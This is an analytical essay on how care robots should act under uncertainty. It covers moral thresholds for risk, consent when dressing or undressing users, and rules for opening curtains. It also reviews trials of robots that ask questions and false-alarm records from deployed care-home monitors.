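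Two 2008 replies, Hawley's *Moral absolutism defended* and a paper by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, defend versions of the threshold view, as Tarsney notes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch apply the threshold separately to each person whom the act might wrong. On their view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death and no single person bears the combined 7.8% risk and could complain about it.

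This reply has an awkward consequence when the victims are chosen at random. In one of Huemer's examples, the per-person threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The threshold forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Similarly, a 1% threshold would forbid a software update with a 1.1% chance of making a robot undress one particular resident against her will. It could permit an update certain to do this to five residents out of a thousand, if nobody could tell which five.

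Tarsney tries to give the threshold a firmer basis using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. His example is a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a match. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as the best possible outcome and breaking one as the worst. If the chance that the man promised is 50% or more, painting dominates watching the match. At 49% it doesn't, because watching the match gives him a 51% chance of at least an enjoyable, blameless afternoon, while painting gives him a 49% chance of anything as good.

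The derivation is neat, but the limit is much too lax for serious duties. Tarsney admits that it would not stop a judge from punishing someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. It also would not stop a robot from undressing someone who has a 49% chance of having refused. He presents the limit as a minimum to which deontologists can add stricter principles.

Tarsney answers the skier problem by judging each choice on its own. The marksman makes two choices even if he carries them out with one bullet, so he may shoot both skiers. But if he can't shoot them separately, he faces a single choice with a 7.8% risk, and he may not shoot. Tarsney concedes that this result is extremely counterintuitive.

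### The same risk every morning

The skiers are an unusual case, but a dressing robot takes the same small risk every day. Suppose that each morning there is an independent 0.1% chance that the robot mistakes a woman's refusal for agreement and undresses her. Each morning's risk is well below a 1% threshold, but the chance that this has happened at least once passes 1% on the eleventh morning and reaches about 31% after a year.

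A threshold for each person doesn't help here, because every risk falls on the same woman. It would allow a robot to dress 365 residents once each, but not to dress one resident 365 times. Huemer raises this difficulty but suggests that it may seem less troubling because repeated risks to one person are rarer. They are normal, however, for a robot that lives with one user.

A limit on total risk would require the robot to stop dressing her on the eleventh day, although that morning is no riskier than the first. Huemer objects to such limits in criminal trials because a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need stronger proof in its next case, which seems unfair to everyone involved.

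Tarsney's method would permit the robot to act on each morning considered separately, but the person who decides how the robot behaves may face only one choice. Tarsney imagines an agent who takes a thousand independent 1% risks of killing an innocent person, each time to save ten others. She might take them over a lifetime, all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a single master button. In every version, at least one innocent death is almost certain. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should draw the line where the thousand separate choices become a single choice. A developer who releases dressing software seems close to pressing the master button, since one decision fixes what happens on thousands of mornings. If so, the developer is accountable for the 31%.

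Tenenbaum reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines taking his dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a severe allergy, which would matter only if the dog and the colleague were stuck in a lift together. An occasional ride is acceptable. If he then becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog daily is a different act from bringing it once, and the total risk is now significant. He could call it a tragic coincidence if the colleague fell ill after a single visit, but not if it happened while he was the operator, because it was then likely to happen sooner or later. The developer of a robot that dresses someone every day is in the same position as the lift operator.

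Tenenbaum's account of what is wrong with ignoring the yearly total seems the most convincing. It is less useful as a specification, because Tenenbaum thinks the line between a trivial risk and endangering someone is vague, and he gives no figure for it.

Huemer gives up absolute duties to solve the paradox. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violation counts with weight *p* × *W*. Suppose that undressing someone against her will is 1,000 times as bad as a morning's help is good. The robot may then run a risk of up to 0.1% each morning. Over a year, the expected benefits and harms both grow 365-fold, so the verdict stays the same and the paradox disappears. But a large enough benefit could then justify overriding even a refusal that everyone had heard.

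The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and by Black, to keep the absolute ban within expected utility theory by capping the value of benefits. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable. For a dressing robot, the cap would rule out overriding a known refusal for the sake of convenience. It could also bring back the problem of repetition, because the total benefit over many mornings would eventually stop growing while the total risk kept rising.

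The distribution of the risk matters as well as its size. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A robot with a low average error rate could fail this test if it often misheard users with slurred speech, because they would bear most of the risk while getting the same help as other users.

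### Mistaken belief in consent

Suppose the software mistakes "I don't want to" for agreement, and the robot undresses the woman who said it. She has still been undressed against her will. At most, the mistake excuses the people who built the robot or set it to work.

Tenenbaum discusses a milder but comparable case, in which a host has a duty not to serve meat to a vegetarian guest. He phones to check, but the guest's malicious twin answers and says that she eats everything, so he serves meat. Tenenbaum allows us to say either that the host failed in his duty but has an excuse, or that the duty didn't apply because he had no way of knowing. For undressing, the first description seems better, since it recognises that the woman had a claim not to be touched. On the second, people might still owe her an apology, but it would be harder to explain what they were apologising for.

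In either case, the host is blameless only because he tried to find out. Tenenbaum points out that the duty can't be "serve vegetarian food if you *know* that the guest is vegetarian", because a host who loved meat could avoid it by never phoning. A care rule can have the same flaw: a robot with a broken microphone would always satisfy "Do not undress the user if the robot detects a refusal". A better rule would require the user's agreement and make the robot check for it.

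The check has to settle whether the condition holds, and evidence that it probably does is not enough. A host who learns that his guest has lived all her life in Texas has some evidence that she eats meat, but he still doesn't know. Likewise, if most residents are happy to get dressed at eight, a particular woman will probably agree, but she may want to stay in bed today. Once she has given a clear answer, asking again wastes her time. Other duties also limit how the information may be gathered. Tenenbaum's host may not torture the twin for information, and a developer may not record everything that happens in a bedroom to improve the robot's guesses about consent.

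How sure someone needs to be seems to depend on what is at stake. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a llama's owner knows that it doesn't spit, so he may let a child pet it even though spitting would upset her. If he then learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life, he should refuse, although he has learned nothing new about whether the llama spits. Tenenbaum suggests that with so much at stake, he may no longer count as *knowing* that it won't. By the same reasoning, a nod might be enough evidence of consent to brush someone's hair but not to remove her underwear. In software, though, this would probably look much like the harm-based threshold that Tenenbaum rejects, since an engineer would have to make the system require more confidence as the possible harm increased.

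When nobody can find out whether a condition holds, the right default depends on the duty. Tenenbaum thinks this particular duty doesn't apply if the host can't find out what his guest eats, although the host may have similar duties or still owe her something afterwards. But someone who isn't sure whether the man next to a terrorist is a bodyguard or a passer-by has to check before shooting. Undressing someone is more like the shooting case, because the robot can avoid the wrong by holding off. Holding off can also do harm, for example if the user is sitting in wet clothes. Townsend and colleagues treat withheld assent as a reason to stop dressing someone, but accept that preventing harm may later justify a different course. At that point it would be safer to call a human carer than to let the robot proceed alone.

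Honest error is a weaker excuse for a manufacturer than for a nurse. A nurse who asks clearly, mishears the answer and stops at the first protest was mistaken about one person. A manufacturer that knows its software will misread one refusal in a thousand as agreement can't claim to be mistaken about the overall result, though it may be able to justify the risk by its benefits.

### Robes and half-open curtains

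The cost formula assumes that the robot has only two options, but often it has more. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor choosing between three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. She should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

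The fallback suggested earlier, offering an undressed user a robe before opening the curtains, is similar. This avoids the worst result whether she is calm or distressed. But the rule never prescribes it, so a robot programmed to choose the action most likely to be correct under the rule would never offer the robe.

A third option, such as offering a robe, is worth taking if its expected harm is lower than that of both other options. In the earlier table, that means below 0.3 when exposure is the worse harm and below 0.7 when refusal is. At the threshold, opening and refusing both have an expected harm of 0.8, so the robe is most useful when those two options are evenly matched. However, a frantic user may see a robot holding out a robe as one more obstacle, and if she needs help putting it on, the robot also needs her consent to touch her.

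Opening the curtains partway doesn't always help. If half-open curtains do half the harm of exposure and give half the relief, the expected net benefit changes in a straight line between closed and open, so one of the two extremes is always at least as good as anything in between. A partial opening is better only if it gives much of the relief for little of the exposure. A gap at the top might do this by letting in daylight above head height. After dark, the robot could turn off the lights before opening the curtains, which would create the situation that Townsend and colleagues describe in their suggested night-time exception.

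The robot can open closed curtains a minute later, but it can't undo what a neighbour has seen through open ones. This favours keeping them closed while the robot asks a question, if the user can answer. But a minute of panic can't be undone either, so the delay should have a short time limit. Trials would need to test how well asking works in practice.

Reversibility sometimes favours acting. When the ALMI robot is in doubt about a fall, it should make the emergency call, because someone can cancel an unnecessary call but nobody can undo the hour an unconscious man spent on the floor.

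### Overriding a calm user's request

The arguments so far presuppose the curtain rule, but its content is also open to dispute. A woman of sound mind may be at home, know that she is undressed and ask the robot to open the curtains. The privacy at stake is her own, which adults may normally give up, so a robot that refuses would be protecting it against her will.

One defence of refusing to open the curtains is that the user may not realise that people outside can see into a lit room, or may have forgotten that her blouse is off. This is a good reason to tell her, but not to overrule her once she knows. Under Townsend and colleagues' rule, the robot explains that it can't open the curtains while she is undressed and gives her no way to insist. Yet their rule for choosing culturally appropriate clothes has an exception for when "the user advises otherwise". The curtain rule could have a similar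 exception, so that the robot opens the curtains if she confirms the request after being told that she is undressed.

A second defence is that the curtains should be closed for the sake of other people, such as children walking past. That may be a legitimate concern, but it is not about her privacy, and it would be strange for it to stop applying when she became upset.

The case for the undress defeater is strongest when the user can't make this decision herself, perhaps because of dementia. The robot would then have to treat her differently from a competent user, and capacity is even harder to infer from a camera than distress. It would be better for people who know her to assess her capacity for this particular decision and set the robot accordingly.

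Competent users could also choose how much risk of exposure to accept in return for fewer refusals. Philosophers disagree about how far to defer to someone's own attitude to risk when choosing for her. Buchak argues that the chooser should apply that person's attitude when weighing the possible effects on her, while Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious than she would be. For curtains in her own home, Buchak's view seems right. A former life model may mind being seen undressed much less than a woman who has never undressed in front of a doctor, so the two shouldn't have to share a threshold.

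### Exposing a distressed user

Townsend and colleagues call the loss of privacy a "justifiable trade-off" when the alternative is distress and psychological harm. If a severely distressed person wants one simple thing, there is a strong case for giving it to her.

Under the resulting rule, if two undressed women ask the robot to open the curtains, it obeys the one who is frantic and refuses the one who is calm. If the rule were meant to respect their choices, the calm woman would have at least as strong a claim, because she is more likely to have thought about the request. A confirmation clause would remove this unfairness, but it would also make the distress detector unnecessary for most competent users, who could have the curtains opened by saying yes a second time.

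If the robot opens the curtains to relieve suffering, it matters whether this would work and whether something less drastic would. Someone who is panicking may regret the exposure an hour later. The robot can also call a support team, and Townsend and colleagues protect the user's privacy more in that case. They provide for voice-only calls because a distressed user may be undressed, and their example rule allows video calls only if she is fully dressed. The design therefore prevents a trained carer from seeing her undressed on a screen, but still lets the robot open her curtains to the street.

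The distress defeater would be easier to justify as a last resort. The robot could first offer a robe and a voice call, and open the curtains only if neither helped and she was still asking the robot to open them.

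## Trials with robots and users

A robot must detect when it is unsure, ask a question and interpret the answer before it can offer a robe or a voice call instead of opening the curtains. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence on different robots, often supplying the robot with the person's state instead of having it judge that state itself.

### Rule-following prototypes

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. One component turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". Others determine what the rules require and send the robot the matching tasks.

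The researchers tested their nine rules on 750 cases. Each case had random values for the conditions and a list of the actions the rules required. The software chose the right actions every time and took 76 milliseconds on average. The tests included a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot, but the researchers used a test program to supply the conditions instead of the robot's sensors, so that its perception would not influence the results. The perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the rules correctly to the conditions it receives, whether or not those conditions are true.

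The test also couldn't reveal a badly written rule, because the expected actions came from the rules. Under one rule, if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open. But the printed rule ends "unless permission was not asked", in which case the robot does nothing. Nobody has asked at the start, so the robot would never ask. The authors probably meant "unless permission was already asked". If the tested version had the printed wording, the test would have counted doing nothing as correct.

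The team also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. When a patient is not exercising, ARI shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. ARI carried out the correct actions, but the paper does not explain whether it perceived the conditions or the researchers supplied them. The demonstration therefore shows that ARI can perform the actions, but not that it can recognise when they are due, which is much harder.

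The software uses the nested reading of "unless", so ARI alerts the nurse only if all the earlier conditions also hold. If a patient finishes every repetition but strains a shoulder, then under this rule, ARI shows the next exercise. The same could happen to a patient who stopped early in pain if the camera counted too many repetitions. The authors deliberately put encouragement first to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software, so patients' safety would depend on software that this test did not cover.

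Another of the nine rules handles distress more safely than the curtain rule does. If a patient wants food outside their diet, the robot explains why they should keep to it and serves the planned meal. If the patient is particularly distressed, it instead serves another meal that the diet allows. The robot's listed capabilities include heart-rate monitoring but no distress detector, so false alarms seem likely, but they would do little harm because both meals fit the diet.

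Casadei and colleagues presented a second prototype, CO-SLEEC, at the 2026 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), using the curtain rule as their example. A programmer writes a separate version of the task for each clause: open the curtains, refuse and explain, or warn the user and open them. The software switches between versions as conditions change. Keeping the ethical variations in one place makes them easier to inspect and revise. The three-page paper describes an implementation for ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, but reports no experiment. It also assumes that the software already has the information that the user is undressed or distressed.

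Tests of robots that learn rules from their users can have the same limitation. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, which revises its norms when users contradict earlier instructions. The researchers fed it written dialogues automatically, one sentence at a time, so it did not have to recognize speech.

### A dressing robot that can ask or stop

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* reports 2025 trials in which a robot arm pulled a sleeve up the left arms of two healthy people from the research group. The robot sensed one condition for itself, the force on the garment. The participants communicated with it through a text chatbot.

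The robot decides whether to continue, ask or stop as follows:

- Up to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg, it continues as normal.
- Between 15 and 35 newtons, it records a possible snag but keeps pulling.
- Above 35 newtons, it pauses and asks whether the user can free the garment. If so, the arm becomes easy to move while the user adjusts the sleeve. If not, the user can tell the robot to stop or to try freeing the garment itself.
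- If the user reports pain, the robot offers to be gentler or to stop. It slows down each time the user asks, and abandons the task if the user wants it to go slower than its minimum speed.

The researchers ran 27 trials and caused the snags on purpose:

| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks the user for help | 12 | 25 of 31 serious snags freed; user stopped the task at the other 6 |
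| Robot frees the snag itself | 9 | 20 of 23 serious snags freed; robot gave up on the other 3 |
| User reports pain | 3 | 1 completed, 2 abandoned at minimum speed |
| No force limit or chatbot | 3 | User pressed the emergency stop every time, at forces of 41 to 60 newtons |

When the robot asked the user for help, 81% of the serious snags came free, compared with 87% when it worked without help. Freeing a snag took about seven seconds on average either way. The authors conclude that complex snags need the user's help, which may be true, but these figures don't show it. Each failure ended the dressing, so the sleeve was left unfinished in half of the trials in which the robot asked for help and a third of those in which it didn't.

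The last row of the table is good evidence for having some way to detect and respond to trouble. It can't show how much the questions contributed, because those trials removed the force limit and the chatbot together.

The force thresholds may not suit the people who need the robot. The researchers based them on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people who were imitating arm postures common after a stroke. In one logged snag, the robot kept pulling for more than seven seconds after the force passed 15 newtons, then paused about 5 milliseconds after it passed 35. A frail woman trying to withdraw her arm might never reach 35 newtons, and the robot would then not ask her anything. The researchers expect to adjust the thresholds for older people and people who have had a stroke.

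The robot did not detect pain, so the user had to report it in writing, which would be difficult for many people with one arm in a sleeve. Still, it seems right for the robot to act on a report of pain without checking it, because a mistaken report only slows dressing or leaves it unfinished.

### Deciding when to ask

A question is worth asking if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the annoyance and delay it causes. Let *L* be the expected harm of the robot's best guess, *r* the chance that the user gives a usable answer, and *k* the cost of asking. If usable answers are always correct and the robot otherwise falls back on its best guess, it should ask when:

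*r* × *L* > *k*

In the earlier case, refusing a distressed user is a harm of 4, exposing a calm one is a harm of 1, and the robot's report of distress has a 30% chance of being correct. If the robot has to act without asking, its best choice is to open the curtains, with an expected harm of 0.7. Suppose asking causes a harm of 0.2. Asking is worthwhile if the resident can answer nine times out of ten, because it prevents an expected harm of 0.63, but not if the resident can answer only one time in five, because it then prevents only 0.14. The robot may therefore need to treat two residents with the same distress score differently.

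Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, used a similar comparison in a feeding robot that picks up pieces of food with a fork. The robot estimates how likely each way of picking up the food is to succeed, with a margin of error. It then calculates how far an optimistic estimate for the runner-up exceeds a pessimistic one for the best option. If this gap is larger than the predicted burden of the question, multiplied by a weighting factor, the robot asks the user which option to use. For example, if the best option has a 70% chance of success and the runner-up 60%, each give or take 15 points, the runner-up could be as good as 75% and the best option as bad as 55%, so the gap is 20 points. With margins of only 3 points, the best option would still be ahead in the worst case, and the robot would not ask.

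To predict the burden, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without limitations. Participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video. The average burden was 0.40 for the first two groups combined and 0.36 for the third. The survey's wording may partly explain the gap, because it mentioned physical effort only to the first two groups.

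The robot's behaviour depended heavily on whose answers it used to predict the burden. These are average results from simulations with banana and carrot:

| When the robot asked | Foods it asked about | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.29 |
| Always | 100% | 0.73 |
| Selectively, using data from people without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| Selectively, using everyone's data | 67% | 0.50 |
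| Selectively, using data from people with limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |

The last version spared users most of the questions but was hardly better at picking up food than a robot that never asked. The averages come from only three runs each and vary widely. Even so, they suggest that a robot designed to avoid bothering disabled people could give them worse help.

The researchers then tried a real robot with 19 people. Eighteen were aged 19 to 31 and had no mobility limitations, and the other was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. Selective asking raised success by 26% compared with never asking. Constant asking was slightly more successful, but the increase in users' reported workload was 47% smaller with selective asking. The robot mostly asked about banana, which is soft and difficult to pick up, and usually picked up carrot and melon without help. The participant with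 multiple sclerosis rated the burden as low in every version. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking for help, but one participant can't show how other disabled users would react.

These users could see the food, and the method assumes that they know the best way to pick it up. If they were wrong, the robot failed to pick up a piece of banana. When a robot asks "Are you very upset?", the user has to report on a state that may itself make it hard to answer.

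A robot that lives with someone can also learn from their earlier answers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe a household robot that can ask what a person intends or what specific help they need, within a limited number of questions. They score it as follows:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

If a robot is right 60% of the time without asking, its score is 0.6. If it asks a question at every other step and is then right 90% of the time, its score is also 0.6 (0.9 ÷ 1.5). A robot that asks at every step can't score above 0.5, even if it is always right.

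In tests with ten simulated people in five simulated homes, robots that could ask questions were more accurate and scored better than one that always guessed. But simulated people do not lose patience, and the score penalizes the tenth question the same as the first. It also penalizes every error equally, so exposing someone at a window would count the same as fetching the wrong cup. A care robot would need different penalties for different errors, as in the formula above.

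### People who may not be able to answer

People with dementia may not know how to answer a robot even when they are willing to. *Evaluating the User Experience and Usability of the MINI Robot* describes laboratory tests with people who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They had trouble understanding the instructions, knowing whether to speak or touch the robot, and deciding what to answer. They relied on an instructor for each task. They had particular difficulty using the touch sensors and switching between speech and touch.

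This makes it hard to design one way of answering that suits everyone. Someone with aphasia may understand a question but be unable to find the words, so pointing at a picture could help. The same picture might confuse someone with dementia who has just learned to answer aloud. Carers would do better to choose a method for each person and check that it works while the person is calm.

A robot can also irritate people by repeating a question that has failed. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* reports on conversations with an ARI robot in a hospital geriatric unit. When ARI repeated itself or failed to respond, participants were confused, amused or impatient. Some joked that it had "blocked ears", and one said, "We're going round in circles here". Someone who is half dressed and frightened would probably find such a failure much less amusing.

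In *Let's make up a story*, a hidden human operator repeated a storytelling robot's prompts or moved on when older adults seemed confused or overwhelmed. The researchers say that an autonomous robot would have to recognise confusion from speech and facial expressions. A robot that asks questions therefore still has to infer the person's state, because it has to notice when a question has failed. A remote operator could do this for a care robot, but would need to see or hear the user at a private moment.

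Robots do not necessarily upset people with dementia. In *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, 16 of 17 people with dementia reported no discomfort during a breathing exercise with a robot, and 15 of 17 reported none while singing. Unease generally came from confusion or worry about performing well, not from fear of the robot. The activities were pleasant and a relative or other care partner took part, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would react to a robot questioning them while they undress.

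*Distributed agency in HRI* describes a care-home trial in which researchers recorded 15 residents' reactions to a robot but could not interview them because their dementia was too severe. A robot would have the same difficulty if it tried to resolve its uncertainty by asking them.

Clinicians assessing pain also have to choose between asking and observing. *Pain in dementia* calls a person's own report the gold standard and warns against giving up on it too early. It cites a suggested cutoff of 18 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, below which people may no longer be able to report pain. Even in early dementia, most people find it too difficult to mark their pain on a line, and later on a yes-or-no question is better. Even simple answers are not always valid, so the review recommends adding observation as dementia progresses.

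Observing people's behaviour and asking them about their pain can give very different results. In *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, scores from observed behaviour correlated at 0.72 with another observational scale but at less than 0.10 with people's own reports. *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia*, a review of nursing-home research, found that residents reported more pain in some comparisons and care assistants reported more in another. It also cites a finding that 78% of healthcare professionals thought people with dementia could not report pain accurately.

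A robot that both asks and observes will therefore need a rule for when the user's answer conflicts with what it observes. When dressing someone, it should stop if they say it hurts, whatever its sensors indicate, but it should not continue just because someone who is crying says it doesn't hurt. A needless pause usually does less harm than continuing to pull on a sore arm. This approach would not settle the curtain rule, where acting on a mistaken "yes, I'm upset" exposes the user.

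### Conflicts between norms

A question can also let the user choose between two norms, as when a robot asks whether privacy or a cooler room matters more. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, discuss a user who refuses medication, which sets respect for autonomy against the prevention of harm. In their approach, the robot does not settle the conflict with the user at the bedside. Doctors, nurses, carers and others decide the priorities in advance, and the robot follows the resulting rules:

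- If the medication is critical and urgent, it gives the medication and calls for support within one minute.
- If the medication is critical but less urgent, it does both within two hours.
- If the medication is not critical, it accepts the refusal and counts it.
- After ten refusals of non-critical medication, it calls for support and resets the count.

The authors present a hypothetical case, without a robot or user trial, and leave interviews with stakeholders to future work. Even in this short set of rules, the wording and the formal version differ on when the robot may give less urgent medication. The wording requires a two-hour wait, but the formal rule lets the robot give it immediately.

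The first two rules are also troubling because they require the robot to give medication that the user has just refused, but don't specify how. Calling a nurse is much easier to defend than putting a tablet in someone's mouth against their will. However, the rules depend on whether a drug is critical, which is relatively easy to establish because a medical record can show it. No record can show whether someone is highly distressed now. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that other cases may require the robot to assess the user's emotional or cognitive state.

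For the curtain rule, the robot could explain its concern and then ask a question: "I think you may be undressed, and people could see in. Shall I still open the curtains?" An experiment by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) supports including the explanation. It tested commands that violated norms, exceeded a robot's abilities or both, and participants' preferences suggested that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses. The question would let a dressed user easily correct the robot and let a competent undressed user insist on opening the curtains.

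### Who wrote the rules and which errors they accept

Calinescu and colleagues describe how potential users and carers helped choose the tasks for the ALMI home robot. But the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists only four writers of its rules, none of them as a user or carer. Their fields were computer science, engineering, social and moral psychology, and moral psychology with law.

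The SLEEC@run.time researchers wrote nine rules and then interviewed four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules. The academics improved the rules, and one proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about why a robot should withhold a patient's data if the patient hasn't consented to sharing it. Two thought this protected autonomy, while a third thought it was simply a legal requirement, and the researchers agreed with the third. A physiotherapist or patient might have raised a more practical objection, for example that the ARI robot encourages people who have stopped exercising before it finds out why they stopped.

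Users and carers also need a say in which errors a robot risks. The feeding robot's designers described its weight for success against burden as the user's preference, but they set it themselves, at 0.7, in the main simulation. Most people would find it hard to choose such a number. It would be easier for them to decide, for example, whether to keep a distress defeater that prevents about 38 wrong refusals but causes about 90 wrong exposures, as with the illustrative detectors used earlier. Their answer might change if the window faces a busy street or the person asking for open curtains has dementia.

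Researchers should ask users and carers separately which error they would mind more. Römhild and colleagues found very little agreement between people with dementia and their carers about the person's mood, so a carer may also misjudge which error that person would mind more. Users should also be able to reject emotion sensing altogether. For competent users, confirming the request could replace the distress defeater.

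## Records of deployed care technology and its legal duties

Care homes already use machines to watch for falls, residents getting out of bed and, in a few places, pain or screaming. Nearly all of these machines alert a person, who decides what to do. Their records show how well detectors work on real residents but are only indirect evidence about a robot that acts on what it detects.

### What deployed systems detect and do

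Pain is probably the closest condition to distress that a commercial product is used to detect. PainChek, an Australian company, says its phone and tablet app detects small facial movements associated with pain, while a carer completes checklists of other signs. The result goes into the resident's record, and staff decide on treatment.

SA Health, South Australia's health department, trialled a system that used sound as well as video at an aged-care home and a specialist residential mental health service from March 2021 to March 2022. The system was programmed to detect falls, calls for help and screams. According to Alalouff, it sent text alerts to an off-site centre, whose operators contacted care staff without seeing any footage.

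Some robots do act on their own, but in response to falls. *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报, describes a care-home robot called Xiaoli. When it detects a fall, it asks whether the person needs help and phones a preset emergency number if it gets no reply within 10 seconds. Like the repaired ALMI rule, it treats silence as a reason to call. This description comes from the manufacturer and includes no error rate. Someone with poor hearing might miss the question, but that would only lead to an unnecessary phone call.

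Other systems rely on people to find out what an alert means. *AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026) describes a radar monitor in the home of an older woman in Wuxi, China. At 1:10 one morning in February, it reported that she had left her bed. A call-centre worker phoned her three times, got no answer, and called her family at 1:15. They went to her home, found that she had slipped in the living room, and reported back at 1:26. The worker called an ambulance at 1:29. An automatic call would have saved 19 minutes, but it would also have sent an ambulance whenever she went to the toilet and didn't hear the phone.

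There seems to be no public evaluation of a deployed care robot that infers distress, agitation or mood, let alone one that changes its behaviour as a result. There also seem to be no field error rates for agitation and pain monitors, so the best evidence is on the detection of falls and bed exits.

### False alarms and misses in routine use

Results from care homes vary widely. At the South Australian sites, 41 of the 57 residents agreed to bedroom devices, either themselves or through a guardian, according to InnovationAus' *'Botched' aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) used ceiling-mounted depth cameras to monitor the rooms of seven residents for 22 to 63 days each in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders (*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*).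 Cheung, Tam and colleagues (2022) tested a bed-exit monitor for three months in a Hong Kong dementia hostel with 17 beds and 26 residents (*A Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) to Prevent Elderly Wandering in Hostels*).

| Monitor | False alarms | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia: falls, calls for help, screams | Over 12,000 in a year, or about 0.6 per resident per day | Over 98% in July–December 2021, 78% in January–March 2022 |
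| Japan: falls | 47, or about one per resident every six days | 35 of 74 (47%) |
| Hong Kong: leaving bed unaided | 3, or about one per bed every 500 nights | None |

The Hong Kong monitor had a much easier task: detecting when someone crossed a fixed boundary around a bed at night, in a hostel where caregivers put everyone to bed at ten. The system's developers also ran the test themselves. Still, the result shows that a machine can reliably detect a clearly defined event in a real home.

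In the South Australian trial, carers set off many of the false alarms while helping residents. In October 2021, the project added an alert for "sit falls", which a carer could trigger by dropping to one knee to help a resident. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that SA Health and the sites had expected up to 10 false alerts a day but got about three times as many. A dressing robot could have the same problem, because it would work while a carer might be kneeling, reaching across the user or blocking the camera.

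The consultancy PwC evaluated the trial, and the miss rates in the table come from news reports of its findings. Those reports don't explain how PwC counted the real events. If it relied on staff records, the true miss rates could differ, because staff don't see every event.

The Japanese study shows how large that problem can be. Two researchers reviewed all the recordings without knowing what the camera or the staff had reported, and found 74 falls within the camera's view. Staff had recorded 21 of them, and the camera had detected 39. A developer who treated the staff records as complete would have counted at least 18 of the camera's correct alerts as false alarms.

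A software update during that study seems to have reduced missed falls but increased false alarms. Before the update, the camera detected 16 of 40 falls and gave about one false alarm per resident every eight days. Afterwards, it detected 23 of 34 falls and gave one false alarm per resident every four or five days. The two phases had different residents, so the update may not explain the whole change. Four of the 74 falls happened while someone was dressing.

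People watching a recording can disagree about whether someone fell. Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, trained four researchers until they classified falls perfectly. The researchers then reviewed 100 new clips and missed 9 of the 50 falls. Slow descents from a bed to the floor were difficult to classify, perhaps partly because the word "fall" is vague. Labels for "highly distressed" are unlikely to be more reliable than these reviewers' labels for falls.

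### What staff do about frequent alarms

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the final months of South Australia's aged-care CCTV trial, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one they left unanswered was a real fall. The system stayed in place after the evaluation but was no longer operational, according to a written government answer, Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022).

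Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2017) spent 175 hours observing three care homes in north-west England for *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*. Some staff ignored their pagers, left the batteries out or claimed that the pagers were broken. Staff also often set off alarms by accident while giving care.

Staff sometimes had good reason to ignore an alarm. They knew whose alarm was likely to go off and whether that resident was somewhere else, so they could dismiss many alarms without checking. This saved a lot of walking, though managers worried about complacency. A robot without that knowledge would have to treat every alarm as equally credible.

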